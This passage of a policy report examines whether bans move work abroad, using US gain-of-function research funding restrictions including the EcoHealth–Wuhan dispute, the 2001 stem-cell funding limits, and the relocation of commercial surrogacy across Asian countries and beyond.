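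Governments that had set rules disagreed about how much containment to require. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) reported that Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced form of the second-highest containment level adequate. Canada required the highest level for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people.

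American flu researchers had a reason to relocate. Kawaoka could not restart his studies while the US government was still writing its guidelines, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013). He also held a post at the University of Tokyo, so he was better placed than most to work elsewhere. But the US health department published its funding rules in February 2013, and waiting a month was much easier than setting up a high-containment programme in another country.

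The second pause was official. In October 2014, after several safety failures at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause generally still allowed testing of natural viruses.

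NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered. Many of the projects soon restarted. The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS. Scientists whose projects were exempted had little reason to leave the country.

The pause ended that month, when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other federal agency set up a similar one. HHS never published how many proposals, if any, scientists withdrew after HHS referred them for review. Those scientists would be the obvious people to ask about moving the work abroad.

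### Did the pause send work to Wuhan?

EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, studied how diseases spread from animals to people. Its NIH grant for research on bat coronaviruses began in June 2014, four months before the funding pause, so the pause cannot have caused it. Over five years, EcoHealth passed roughly $600,000 of the grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose scientists it had worked with for about a decade.

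The pause applied to American money wherever scientists spent it, so an experiment that NIH could not fund in North Carolina was equally ineligible in Wuhan. The pause could therefore have shifted more of the work to Wuhan only if somebody else paid, or if NIH watched its foreign grantees less closely.

In May 2016, NIH staff told EcoHealth that some of the experiments planned in Wuhan appeared to fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth disagreed, and in July NIH accepted its argument on the condition that EcoHealth stop the work and tell NIH immediately if any of the modified viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original.

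Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longstanding critic of such research, told a Senate hearing in August 2022 that the Wuhan work met the pause's definition and that NIH should not have funded it. Defenders of the decision reply that the scientists had not made the virus more transmissible, because both the original virus and the modified ones could infect human cells.

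Later evidence supported Ebright's side. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the modified viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. NIH described the result as unexpected, which is a partial defence because whether the pause applied depended on what scientists could reasonably expect beforehand. But NIH had set the tenfold limit because it thought some increase was possible, and it relied on EcoHealth to report one.

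The argument is partly about what counts as gain-of-function research. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's deputy director, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not in the narrower sense that the rules covered. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding the same month, and in January 2025 barred it from federal money for five years.

Ebright seems to have the better case that NIH applied the pause too loosely. Yet even if he is entirely right, NIH allowed an existing project to continue, which is different from driving a project out of the United States. Three things could have happened in Wuhan, and the evidence for each is different:

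- **Relocation.** An American team would have had to take a paused project to Wuhan. There seems to be no documented case of this.
- **Collaboration already under way.** This describes the EcoHealth grant. It also describes a study that Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina published in 2015, with the Wuhan virologist Shi Zhengli as a co-author. Baric's team did the experiments in North Carolina. They had begun before the pause, and NIH let them continue.
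- **Substitution.** Chinese scientists could have used Chinese money for experiments that American laboratories had to stop. This is quite possible, since the Wuhan institute had its own domestic funding. To blame the pause, though, one would have to show that these scientists did more of this work than they would have done anyway.

How COVID-19 began remains unresolved, and the answer would not show whether research moved abroad. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority thought both an accident and a natural origin were still plausible. The work behind an accident in Wuhan could have been Chinese from the start, and American scientists could have moved other experiments to China even if the virus came from an animal market.

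### What publication counts can show

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has made the broadest survey of this research. Its analysts used machine learning and expert review to find about 7,000 papers, published between 2000 and mid-2022, that involved gain-of-function or loss-of-function work on pathogens. *Loss-of-function research* removes or weakens one of a pathogen's abilities, which often makes the pathogen less dangerous. Researchers affiliated with American institutions contributed to about half of the papers.

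The survey shows that scientists in many countries do this research and often work together, but it cannot show whether the 2014 pause moved any of it abroad. It gives one total for 22 years, which hides any change after October 2014. Even yearly totals would mix risky experiments with much safer ones, since more of the papers include loss-of-function work than gain-of-function work. An author's affiliation also doesn't show where the experiment took place. A paper by one scientist in Wisconsin and another in Beijing counts as American whichever of them did the laboratory work.

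The pause was also small compared with the field. The survey includes an average of about 310 papers a year, and chance alone would typically move a yearly count of that size up or down by about 18 (the square root of 310). If each of the 18 letters had stopped one paper a year, the loss would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

A better study would trace the lead scientist of each paused project and find out whether they dropped the work, waited, got an exemption, found private money or passed the experiments to a partner abroad. There were only about 20 projects, so a determined researcher could probably do this by telephone.

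### The stem-cell limits of 2001

Economists have much better estimates of the effects of an earlier funding limit. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money. The restriction lasted until 2009 and covered a young field whose papers could be traced back to a few founding discoveries.

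Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers that built on those discoveries and compared American and foreign output before and after the policy. They used similar research that the policy did not affect to estimate what would have happened without the policy. American scientists produced 35% to 40% fewer of these papers than expected.

Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, mainly because of scientists at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners. This broadly agrees with Vakili and colleagues' finding that American research lagged only briefly. The elite universities could raise private money, and foreign partners could do work that an American laboratory could not charge to a federal grant.

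A few scientists moved. The best known was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in 2001. He announced his move in July, a few weeks before Bush announced the policy, but American scientists already feared restrictions. Most scientists stayed and changed their funders or collaborators.

A count of American papers can't show whether the missing research moved abroad. Some of it may have been done in Britain or Israel, but scientists may also have delayed some of it or switched to other subjects.

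If virologists behaved like stem-cell scientists, the 2014 pause should have led to more foreign collaboration and very few emigrants. The effect may have been smaller because the pause lasted about three years, compared with eight for the stem-cell restrictions, and NIH exempted nearly half of the projects. But it may have been larger because states such as California replaced some of the lost stem-cell money, while no state seems likely to pay for making bird flu more transmissible. A virologist determined to continue the work would therefore have had fewer sources of funding at home.

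### From a pause to a ban

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH responded with its *Implementation Update* (2025) two days later and a second notice in June. According to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers, the June notice ended support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest.

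The suspensions affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to an article reposted by the Chinese site Huxiu. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

A permanent policy followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to biological agents in general rather than to a fixed list. It defines research as dangerous if the research could seriously harm society and either aims at one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026)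 called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

The policy has a separate category, *international research of concern*, defined by where and with whom scientists work as well as by the experiment.

| Research | Can it receive federal money? |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, in the US or abroad | No |
| Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes | Only after an independent federal board finds that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
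| Life-sciences research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad with an institution or person of concern | No, however safe the experiment |
| Other potentially threatening research in a country with inadequate oversight | Only after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work |

The international rules are the clearest response to the Wuhan dispute. Under the 2014 pause, NIH had to decide whether EcoHealth's experiments were likely to strengthen a virus. The new policy requires NIH to refuse funding for even a harmless experiment at the Wuhan institute if the institute is on the government's list or in a listed country.

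Violations carry heavy penalties for anyone who depends on grants. A scientist or institution can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of new life-sciences funding, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. A scientist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Funding agreements must also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, which would make it easier to sue an institution for fraud if it lied about complying.

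The policy also covers some privately funded research. A university that takes federal life-sciences funding must report every year on risky projects paid for by others. The policy only "strongly" encourages similar precautions at institutions without federal money, though ignoring them could hurt a later application for federal funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work by Americans would require new legislation. A November 2026 policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend screening to every supplier.

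The funding ban was not yet fully in effect in the autumn of 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that suspended projects would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described them as paused in early September. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), agencies have 90 days to set up the review board and 120 to publish guidance, which would make the guidance due in mid-to-late November. But the policy itself gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which would be January 2027. It is unclear whether agencies met the earlier deadline.

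Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) complained that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work is unclear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* excerpts a report in which Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said that agencies could make the policy anything from too permissive to too restrictive. A vague rule with a five-year penalty will probably frighten some people away from useful work, including work the board would have approved.

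### What a ban achieves if other countries continue

According to the policy, dangerous gain-of-function research should not happen anywhere, but the US government can only withhold its own money. HHS has asked other countries to join in, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, but they are free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service had warned in 2025 that restrictions could push researchers towards countries with looser rules, or towards private institutions beyond federal oversight.

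This objection is serious because a pandemic that starts abroad can reach the United States within days. Let *f* be the share of the stopped work that restarts elsewhere because of the ban, and let *r* be the risk of a disastrous accident there divided by the risk in an American laboratory. The ban lowers the total risk from the stopped work if *f* × *r* is less than 1. For example, if foreign laboratories are three times as dangerous, the risk falls by 40% if a fifth of the work moves, but rises by 50% if half of it does.

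Nobody knows either number, but *f* was probably low after 2014, because no paused project is known to have moved abroad. It could be higher now because the ban is permanent and scientists can't wait for it to end. Foreign experiments that would have happened anyway don't count towards *f*. They limit what an American ban can achieve, but they are no reason for the United States to fund similar experiments.

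American grants also gave the US government some influence over research abroad. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam took US money, so American conditions could affect its work. Under the new policy, the government keeps that influence in countries whose oversight it accepts and gives it up in countries of concern. It will lose some of its information about Chinese laboratories, although EcoHealth's late report suggests that this information was never very good.

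Virologists may find it easier to continue their research at a private laboratory in the United States than to move abroad. A virologist who joins a US company can keep the same house and colleagues, and doesn't need a visa or a foreign government's permission. Congress could prevent this with an ordinary law, without persuading any other country to do the same.

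## How commercial surrogacy moved as India, Thailand, Nepal and Cambodia closed

Surrogacy agencies, unlike the virologists whose American funding stopped in 2014, are known to have moved repeatedly as India, Thailand, Nepal and Cambodia closed commercial surrogacy to foreigners between 2012 and 2016. One agency, New Life, lost its programmes in Thailand, Nepal and Cambodia in little more than two years and moved on to Laos and Kenya.

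Surrogacy relies on established medicine. Doctors have used IVF since 1978, and a surrogate faces mostly familiar medical risks. Governments restrict the trade mainly because rich clients can exploit poor women, and because a child born in one country for parents in another can end up without legal parents or a nationality. Many clients cannot lawfully pay a surrogate at home, and the trade is easier to move than most restricted practices because a host country needs little more than a competent IVF clinic and women willing to carry the children.

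### How the trade works

Most surrogates now carry an embryo made from another woman's egg. The *intended parents*, who will raise the child, may use their own egg and sperm or pay a donor. A laboratory can freeze the embryo, and a courier can fly it to the country where the surrogate will receive it.

In *Mapping Global Surrogacy*, Pande (2025) gives the example of a New Delhi clinic that fertilises an egg from a Ukrainian, South African or Georgian donor with the intended father's sperm. The embryo then goes to a country such as Ghana or Kenya, where the surrogate may have come from somewhere else. After the birth, the parents take the baby home to yet another country.

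An agent usually arranges all this. Many agents are former clients, which helps them win the trust of new ones. Some agencies own clinics, but others only give advice and make introductions, so they have almost nothing to relocate when a country closes.

Agents can also split the work between countries to avoid one country's rules, as John Zhang did with mitochondrial replacement. Ukraine allows surrogacy only for married heterosexual couples. *Reprowebs* (König and Jacobson, 2023) reports that in 2019 an agent in Kyiv said the business served gay couples by having the Ukrainian surrogate cross a border for the medical treatment, the birth or both.

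Price is the other reason to travel. Surrogacy in the United States costs $120,000 to $150,000, of which the surrogate usually receives $25,000 to $35,000, according to *Moral frameworks of commercial surrogacy within the US, India and Russia*. News Deeply's *The Dark Side of Cambodia's Surrogacy Boom* reported that parents could once pay as little as $15,000 in India.

### Four countries close

India permitted commercial surrogacy in 2002 and became the first large, cheap host country. No statute governed the clinics. Many surrogates lived in hostels where staff supervised them throughout the pregnancy, and few could have afforded to fight a foreign couple for custody.

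Estimates of the Indian trade are poor. Pande cites $2.5 billion and 25,000 births a year by 2012, about half of them for foreigners. That works out at $100,000 a birth, several times what clients paid. *Moral frameworks* cites profits of more than $400 million a year. At $15,000 a birth, 25,000 births would bring in $375 million, so the lower figure is much more believable, though it is probably revenue, not profit.

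India closed in stages. In 2012 new visa rules shut out gay couples and single people. In 2015, after several scandals, the government barred foreigners altogether. In December 2021 parliament passed the Surrogacy (Regulation) Act, which banned paid surrogacy for Indians too.

Agents had about three years between India's first limits and its bar on foreigners, and they used that time to set up in other countries. Bill Houghton, the founder of the agency Sensible Surrogacy, took his business to Thailand. New Life and the Israeli agency Tammuz Family expanded into Nepal. Indian clinics kept part of the trade by making embryos for export.

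Thailand's Medical Council issued a guideline against paid surrogacy in 2002, but it was not binding (Hibino, 2022, *Ongoing Commercialization of Gestational Surrogacy due to Globalization of the Reproductive Market*). By the early 2010s, surrogates in Thailand were having several hundred babies a year for foreigners. Two scandals in the summer of 2014 ended this trade. In one, foreign clients had allegedly abandoned a baby with Down's syndrome, known as Gammy. In the other, a Japanese businessman had commissioned at least 12 babies from different surrogates.

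Thai authorities raided clinics, some of which shipped their frozen embryos abroad. Thailand then passed the Protection for Children Born Through Assisted Reproductive Technologies Act in 2015. The act allows only unpaid surrogacy, and only for married heterosexual couples that include a Thai citizen.

Nepal had no surrogacy law, and most of the surrogates there were Indian women. After the April 2015 earthquake, news reports showed foreign parents flying out with their babies while the surrogates stayed behind. Nepal's Supreme Court suspended surrogacy that August, and the cabinet banned it in September.

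Many agents then moved to Cambodia, where an IVF laboratory had opened in Phnom Penh in September 2014. Bangkok Post's *A new danger is born as surrogacy moves to Cambodia* quoted an industry expert who said Thai operators had "jumped the border". BioEdge's *Surrogacy business shifts to Cambodia* reported at least 14 new clinics in Phnom Penh, mostly Thai. Most of the surrogates were also Thai, because Cambodians disapproved of the practice. In November 2015 the Cambodian government said it regarded commercial surrogacy as human trafficking, and in October 2016 the health ministry banned it by decree.

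| Country | Trade with foreigners took off | Closed to foreigners | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2002 | 2015 | 13 years |
| Thailand | About 2010 | 2015 | 5 years |
| Nepal | About 2013 | September 2015 | 2 years |
| Cambodia | September 2014 | October 2016 | 2 years |

The later hosts closed sooner partly because the trade arrived suddenly and partly because their governments had seen what happened in neighboring countries. India's clinics had a decade to grow, while Cambodia received agents from three closed countries within about a year. Hibino blames this sudden concentration of customers for many of the scandals.

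### Where the agencies went next

Houghton told Pande that when Thailand closed, an agency could move to "the next easiest spot" or "the next secure spot". New Life kept choosing the easiest spot. After Cambodia it went to Laos, where the law was vague, and later to Kenya, which has no surrogacy law. Thai clinics also tried Myanmar. BioEdge reported that one agency in Laos warned clients that the country was "a one-party socialist republic".

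Houghton and Tammuz had both been through a sudden closure, and they turned to countries with clearer rules. Closing a host country therefore does not always send the trade somewhere worse, because some agents learn that a lack of law is bad for business.

Georgia had allowed commercial surrogacy since 1997 and Ukraine since 2002, so clients could turn to either when the Asian host countries closed. By 2022 Ukraine was the world's second-largest surrogacy market. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, some Ukrainian surrogates went to Cyprus and much of the business moved to Georgia, where only 5% of clients are now Georgian. Georgian clinics recruit surrogates from Central Asia, and a shortage of women has led agencies to move into Armenia and Albania.

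The Mexican state of Tabasco had become a destination for foreigners seeking surrogates by about 2010, but Mexico shut them out in 2016. It reopened in 2021, when the Supreme Court allowed paid surrogacy, including for same-sex couples, and left the detailed rules to the states. Colombia and Ghana, like Kenya, attract foreigners because they have few or no rules on surrogacy.

The Asian trade has continued underground. *Wombs for hire* (Jones, July 2026) described a Thai woman about to hand over the third baby she had carried for pay, this time to a father from China. Commercial surrogacy was by then illegal in Thailand, Laos and Cambodia. Surrogacy360's summary of the investigation, also titled *Wombs for hire* (2026), reports that other Chinese clients go to Georgia or Armenia. China bans surrogacy but gives citizenship to children born through it abroad, so Chinese clients risk less by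 travelling.

More places may soon close to foreign clients. *Сурогатне материнство в Україні 2026* (Дяченко, 2026) describes two Ukrainian bills that would restrict surrogacy for foreigners, with up to five years in prison for some offences. *State lawmakers to explore banning foreign nationals from using Texas surrogates* (Ma, 2026) reported in July that Texas legislators plan to consider a similar restriction. The state's Republican Party objects that children born to surrogates for foreign clients become US citizens. A Texas ban would probably just send clients to California, but Ukraine would be harder to replace at the same price.

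### How much of the trade disappeared

Nobody counts surrogate births worldwide, so tracing where the agencies moved is much easier than measuring how many of their clients moved with them. Pande puts the world market at over $4 billion in 2015 and cites a projection that it would double by 2025, but a projection is not evidence of how the closures affected it.

Simple arithmetic makes the more dramatic figures look implausible. Jones's article gives an estimate of $15 billion a year. If that covers only Thailand, Laos and Cambodia, it is almost twice the projection for the whole world. Another estimate puts Ukraine's earnings from foreign clients at $1.5 billion a year. At a typical price of about $45,000, that would require more than 30,000 births a year, over twice as many as India supposedly had for foreigners at its peak.

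Australia's citizenship records are far better evidence. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Review of Surrogacy Laws* (2025), a discussion paper, reports that 361 children born abroad through surrogacy became Australian citizens by descent in the year to June 2024. The most common countries of birth were the United States, Georgia, Canada, Colombia and Ukraine. Another 333 children followed in the next 11 months, almost exactly the same rate. Australians had switched from the four closed Asian countries to others, and enough of them could still find a surrogate to keep the numbers steady.

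Overall, though, the closures probably did reduce the trade. If India had 12,500 births a year for foreigners, the 14 clinics in Phnom Penh would have needed to handle about 900 each to replace them. That is hardly plausible, so unless the Indian figure is badly inflated, most of those clients went further away or gave up. Many could not have paid three times as much in Ukraine, and Ukraine did not accept gay couples or single people.

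Pande argues that bans displace surrogacy but do not end it. The movement of agencies is strong evidence of displacement. But Pande profiled only six agencies, chosen partly because they were prominent, and all six had survived. Pande also mentions that many agents disappeared when a country closed, some for good. Studying the survivors tends to make the trade look more resilient than it was.

Legal surrogacy became rare in Thailand. A government committee had approved only 140 cases by January 2018, according to Hibino, compared with several hundred births a year for foreigners before the ban.

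### Who paid for the sudden closures

A surrogacy ban that takes effect immediately affects women who are already pregnant. Pande spoke by Skype to eight Indian surrogates in Nepal around the time the country closed to commercial surrogacy. They did not know whether they were there legally or would be paid in full. They felt abandoned, mainly by their own government rather than by the intended parents.

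Thai authorities began treating surrogacy as human trafficking and threatened to arrest surrogates. Houghton spent most of a year closing his business and getting clients home with their babies, some of whom he moved out of the country "under cover of darkness".

Cambodia offered a transition period, until January 8, 2018, during which surrogates could hand over the children without facing prosecution. But parents living abroad still needed a DNA test and a court's permission to take a child home, and slow embassies often added to the delay. A baby could be stuck in Cambodia until the paperwork was finished.

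Surrogates whose pregnancies began later fared worse. In 2018, Cambodian police arrested more than 30 pregnant women. A court released them after several months on condition that they raise the children themselves, though the embryos came from other people. In December 2024, a court convicted 13 Filipino women of human trafficking for acting as surrogates. A royal pardon let them go home later that month. The clients and most of the agents were abroad, so the surrogates, whom the ban was meant to protect, were the easiest people to arrest.

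Thai women who still work as surrogates have to travel more. The researcher Elina Nilsson found that they go to China, Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam to receive embryos and give birth, according to Uppsala University's *The vulnerability of surrogate mothers in a global market* (2022). A surrogate in an illegal programme abroad has little chance of suing an agent who fails to pay her, and she may avoid going to a hospital if something goes wrong.

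Much of this harm came from how governments closed the trade, not from the decision to close it. They could have banned new embryo transfers, let existing pregnancies finish and guaranteed papers for the babies. A one-year grace period would have covered nearly all of these pregnancies.

### Punishing citizens for surrogacy abroad

A home country can also try to stop its citizens from travelling for surrogacy. Every Australian state and territory bans commercial surrogacy. The Australian Capital Territory, New South Wales and Queensland, where more than half of Australians live, also make it a crime for their residents to use it abroad.

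Prosecutors have not enforced these laws. Judges referred families for possible prosecution in at least four cases (two in 2011, one in 2021 and one in 2025), but the Australian Law Reform Commission found that none led to charges. Queensland prosecuted some people, though, under an older law that banned all surrogacy, including unpaid arrangements within Australia.

Prosecutors have reason to hesitate because jailing the parents would harm the child. The law also discourages parents from coming forward. In some states they can ask a court to recognise them as the legal parents after a commercial arrangement, but they often have to admit to a crime to do so, Catholic News Agency reported.

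The commission found that the unenforced law deters some people, while others ignore or evade it. Not all of the 361 children are evidence of lawbreaking, because Canada allows only unpaid surrogacy, which a Sydney resident can lawfully use there. A fair test of the law's effect would compare overseas surrogate births per head in the three jurisdictions with those in the rest of Australia.

In 2024, Italy went further and extended its domestic ban on all surrogacy to Italians who use a surrogate abroad, even where surrogacy is legal. They risk up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €1 million. There seems to be no public record of a conviction yet. The law is only two years old, so the lack of convictions is weak evidence that Italy will be as lenient as Australia.

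In November 2026 Australia's parliament received the Australian Law Reform Commission's final report, *Enhancing Responsible Access* (2026), which found that about 80% of Australian surrogacy arrangements take place overseas. The commission wants to replace the criminal bans with civil penalties, which a regulator could enforce without treating the parents as criminals. According to Carolino's *Law Reform Commission suggests national approach to overseas surrogacy* (2026), parents would have to register an overseas arrangement beforehand, take legal advice in both countries and avoid the riskiest arrangements. This looks like an improvement on the criminal bans, under which nobody has served a prison sentence. Whether it works will depend on the regulator fining people who don't register.

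### Prohibition or regulation

In June 2026, several governments launched a declaration calling for an international moratorium on surrogacy as a step towards a permanent ban. They say the practice exploits women, according to Kumar's *Countries Worldwide Call for Abolition of Surrogacy* (2026). A report to the UN Human Rights Council has also recommended phasing out all surrogacy, according to Xinhua's *China reaffirms ban on all forms of surrogacy* (2026).

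The case for prohibition is strongest where the surrogate is poor and the client is rich. A woman who can earn more from one pregnancy than from years of ordinary work may accept conditions she would otherwise refuse, and she cannot quit halfway through the pregnancy. Hibino adds that unpaid surrogacy easily becomes paid surrogacy through generous "expenses". A ban can also protect women in the country that passes it, even if the trade moves elsewhere. Cambodia's ban greatly reduced the opportunities for foreign clients to hire surrogates there.

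But prohibition takes away income that some women want. When India proposed allowing only close relatives to act as surrogates, surrogates joined a protest organised by Nayna Patel, who ran a large clinic in Anand. Patel, who had a business to defend, said that relatives made up only 25 of every 1,000 surrogacy cases there. Some feminists opposed the proposal because they feared that families would pressure women into carrying children without pay.

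Bans also leave a dangerous black market. China's health commission says unqualified staff in illegal surrogacy businesses misuse fertility drugs, which can kill women or damage their ovaries. This is a reason to enforce the ban, as the commission argues, but a woman in a licensed clinic would not face the same danger.

Supporters of regulation want surrogates to have their own lawyers, medical screening and a contract, and want the child to have legal parents from birth. Thailand's small system of legal surrogacy gives their case some support. About a third of its surrogates were not related to the parents, and an official told Hibino that no major problems had come up, though officials are not neutral about their own programme.

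Some people travel for surrogacy even when it is legal at home. Britain has allowed unpaid surrogacy since the 1980s, yet one study cited by Hibino counted 162 children born to British parents through surrogacy abroad and 136 at home. Parents said they could not find a surrogate in Britain or wanted an agency to manage the process. Israel has allowed paid surrogacy since 1996, but at first only for married heterosexual couples, so gay and single Israelis went abroad, and the agency Tammuz developed to serve them.

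The Australian commission's plan deals with part of this by licensing organisations to match parents with surrogates and making sure surrogates do not lose money, but it would keep the ban on paying them a profit. The ban avoids the worst pressure on poor women. It may also leave Australia with too few surrogates, and parents who cannot find one will still be able to go to Georgia.

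## How often banned work moved and what stopped it

Restricted work went abroad in three of the six cases: stem-cell treatment, mitochondrial replacement and commercial surrogacy. Nobody has shown that it did in the other three, although would-be cloners and embryo editors talked about moving.

| Practice | What was restricted | Move announced? | Work abroad confirmed? | Scale abroad | What it produced | Outcome |
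|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Cloning a baby | Yes, by Clonaid | No | None shown | Claims of 14 babies, no evidence | Faded out |
| Unapproved stem-cell treatment | Selling cells without trials and a licence | Yes, by several companies | Yes | Roughly 10,000 to 30,000 patients a year from South Korea alone | Little good evidence of benefit, some deaths | Continues, abroad and at home |
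| Mitochondrial replacement | Use on patients in the US without FDA permission; in Spain, use without special approval | Yes, though Zhang disclosed his only afterwards | Yes | At least 16 children | Births, but no proof that it treats infertility | Continues and has spread |
| Embryo editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Preventive has looked for a host country | No | None known | Nothing abroad; He Jiankui's three children were born in his own country | Search continues |
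| Risky pathogen research | US federal funding | No | No known relocation | Unknown | Nothing traceable to a move | Partly paused in the US, now under a stricter funding ban |
| Commercial surrogacy | Paying a surrogate | Yes, by many agencies | Yes | 361 children in a year for Australians alone | Children, some of them stranded for a time | Moved on and continues |

How often banned work moved depends heavily on what is counted. None of the 21 pathogen projects that the US government halted in 2014 is known to have moved, while one surrogacy agency, New Life, changed countries several times.

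### Why three in six is not a rate

People remember these six practices partly because somebody tried to take them abroad. Suppose only one ban in ten sends work to another country, and a researcher looking for examples hears about 90% of those bans but only 10% of the others. Out of 100 bans, the researcher would hear of nine that moved work and nine that did not, and would estimate that half of all bans move work abroad.

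Secret work biases the count the other way, because the count misses it. Zhang revealed what he had done in New York in his own paper, and a reporter exposed He Jiankui, so a more careful person might have escaped notice. Secrecy probably matters little for surrogacy and stem cells, because those businesses have to advertise. It matters more for embryo editing and pathogen research, where a few people could work quietly for years.

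Adding more examples of medical travel would not make the sample more representative. In *Circumvention Tourism*, the legal scholar Glenn Cohen also covers abortion, assisted suicide and the genital cutting of girls, but he chose them because people travel for them. People also travel to buy organs, so adding that case would not help either. According to *Medical Tourism*, selling organs is illegal in every country except Iran, though some countries tolerate a grey market.

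A better sample would include rarely discussed bans. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) suggested several for countries to consider, including bans on growing a human being outside the body, putting a human embryo into an animal, and transplanting animal ovaries or testes into people. None of these procedures has become a known trade anywhere. Adding them would change the count from three in six to three in nine, but it would not show that bans work, because nobody can grow a human being outside the body and hardly anyone wants the other two procedures.

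No study seems to start with a list of bans and follow each one. The best measurement of any single case is Furman, Murray and Stern's work on the 2001 American limits on stem-cell funding. A broader study could start with the national laws on cloning and inheritable genetic changes that Annas and colleagues listed in a 2002 appendix. For each law, researchers would record whether anyone in that country had wanted to do the banned work and, if so, where they went. Choosing the laws before looking at the results would remove most of the selection bias.

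### What stopped the work and what only moved it

Obstacles that exist in every country, such as a technique that doesn't work, stopped work without moving it. Obstacles in a single country usually moved the work elsewhere, unless the people doing it depended on that country's money or on their colleagues' good opinion.

A technique's failure stops a business only if customers can see that it failed. A couple who pay for a clone can tell if they don't get a baby, but a patient with back pain may credit an injection for relief that would have come anyway. That is why human cloning businesses failed before 2013, while stem-cell clinics did well without showing that their treatments worked. Technical failure can also be temporary, and it became a less reliable barrier to human cloning once scientists had cloned human embryos.

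Weak demand probably helped keep cloning from coming back, and it also helps explain why pathogen research didn't move abroad. Patients don't pay for research that makes bird flu more transmissible, so a virologist who loses a grant has no paying customers in another country to move for.

A safer substitute reduces demand in every country, but only for the use it replaces. Reprogrammed cells removed most of the scientific reason to clone embryos. Most couples with a genetic disease in the family can use embryo testing instead of editing or mitochondrial replacement. Businesses then look for other customers, as Darwin Life did when it turned to infertility patients. Embryo-editing companies may do the same by offering enhancement.

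When a country closes to foreigners seeking surrogacy, the trade mostly moves elsewhere, but the move can take years. Page Provan's *Surrogacy Laws in Australia and New Zealand* (2023) gives yearly figures for Australian children born through surrogacy abroad, based on citizenship applications. The number averaged about 255 a year from 2012 to 2015. It fell to 164 in 2017 as India, Thailand, Nepal and Cambodia closed, then rose to 275 in 2020. Had the earlier rate continued, about 250 more children would have been born between 2016 and 2019, though some would-be parents may have just waited. LSJ's *Surrogacy in Australia* calls the trade a game of "whack-a-mole" and lists 13 countries that Australians have used.

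Host countries can also refuse foreigners from the start. By 2012 several countries allowed assisted suicide, but according to Cohen all of them except Switzerland required the patient to be a resident. British citizens could still go to Switzerland, where roughly 107 had ended their lives with the group Dignitas.

Prosecution stopped He Jiankui while he was in prison, but its effect on other people is less clear. Denis Rebrikov gave up his plan to edit embryos in Russia before He was sentenced, and American companies began raising money for embryo editing afterward. In Cambodia, the police mostly caught surrogates, which left the surrogacy agencies free to move.

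Withdrawing government money works best when the government is the main source of funding. After the United States limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research, a few scientists emigrated, but most stayed and found new funders, so the limits delayed much of the work without ending it. Clonaid and the stem-cell clinics had private money and could ignore funding limits.

A home country can also make what people buy abroad less useful to them. Cohen reports that French courts refused to recognise American declarations of parenthood after surrogacy, and in one case barred the couple from ever adopting the children. This could deter clients more than a fine would, since they want to be legal parents, but it also harms the child. Courts do not always refuse recognition. JURIST's *Italy dispatch* (2026) describes an Italian ruling that recognised three legal parents for a child born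 through surrogacy abroad.

The threat of professional disgrace seems to stop work more often than it drives it abroad, because a scientist's reputation follows them to another country. It probably did more than the law to keep skilled people from trying to clone a baby. But it has little effect on clinic doctors who earn their living from patients, and it works only if colleagues object publicly. He Jiankui went ahead with his plan after the scientists who disapproved told him so in private.

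A licensed route at home stops people from travelling abroad only if they are eligible and it has room for them. Britain's mitochondrial programme, for example, does not cover infertility. LSJ cites research by Ezra Kneebone and others in which 92% of Australians seeking a surrogate would have preferred to find one at home. Yet Page Provan counts about four surrogate births abroad for each one in Australia. Licensing can even draw work from other countries, as Japan's rules did with Korean stem-cell patients.

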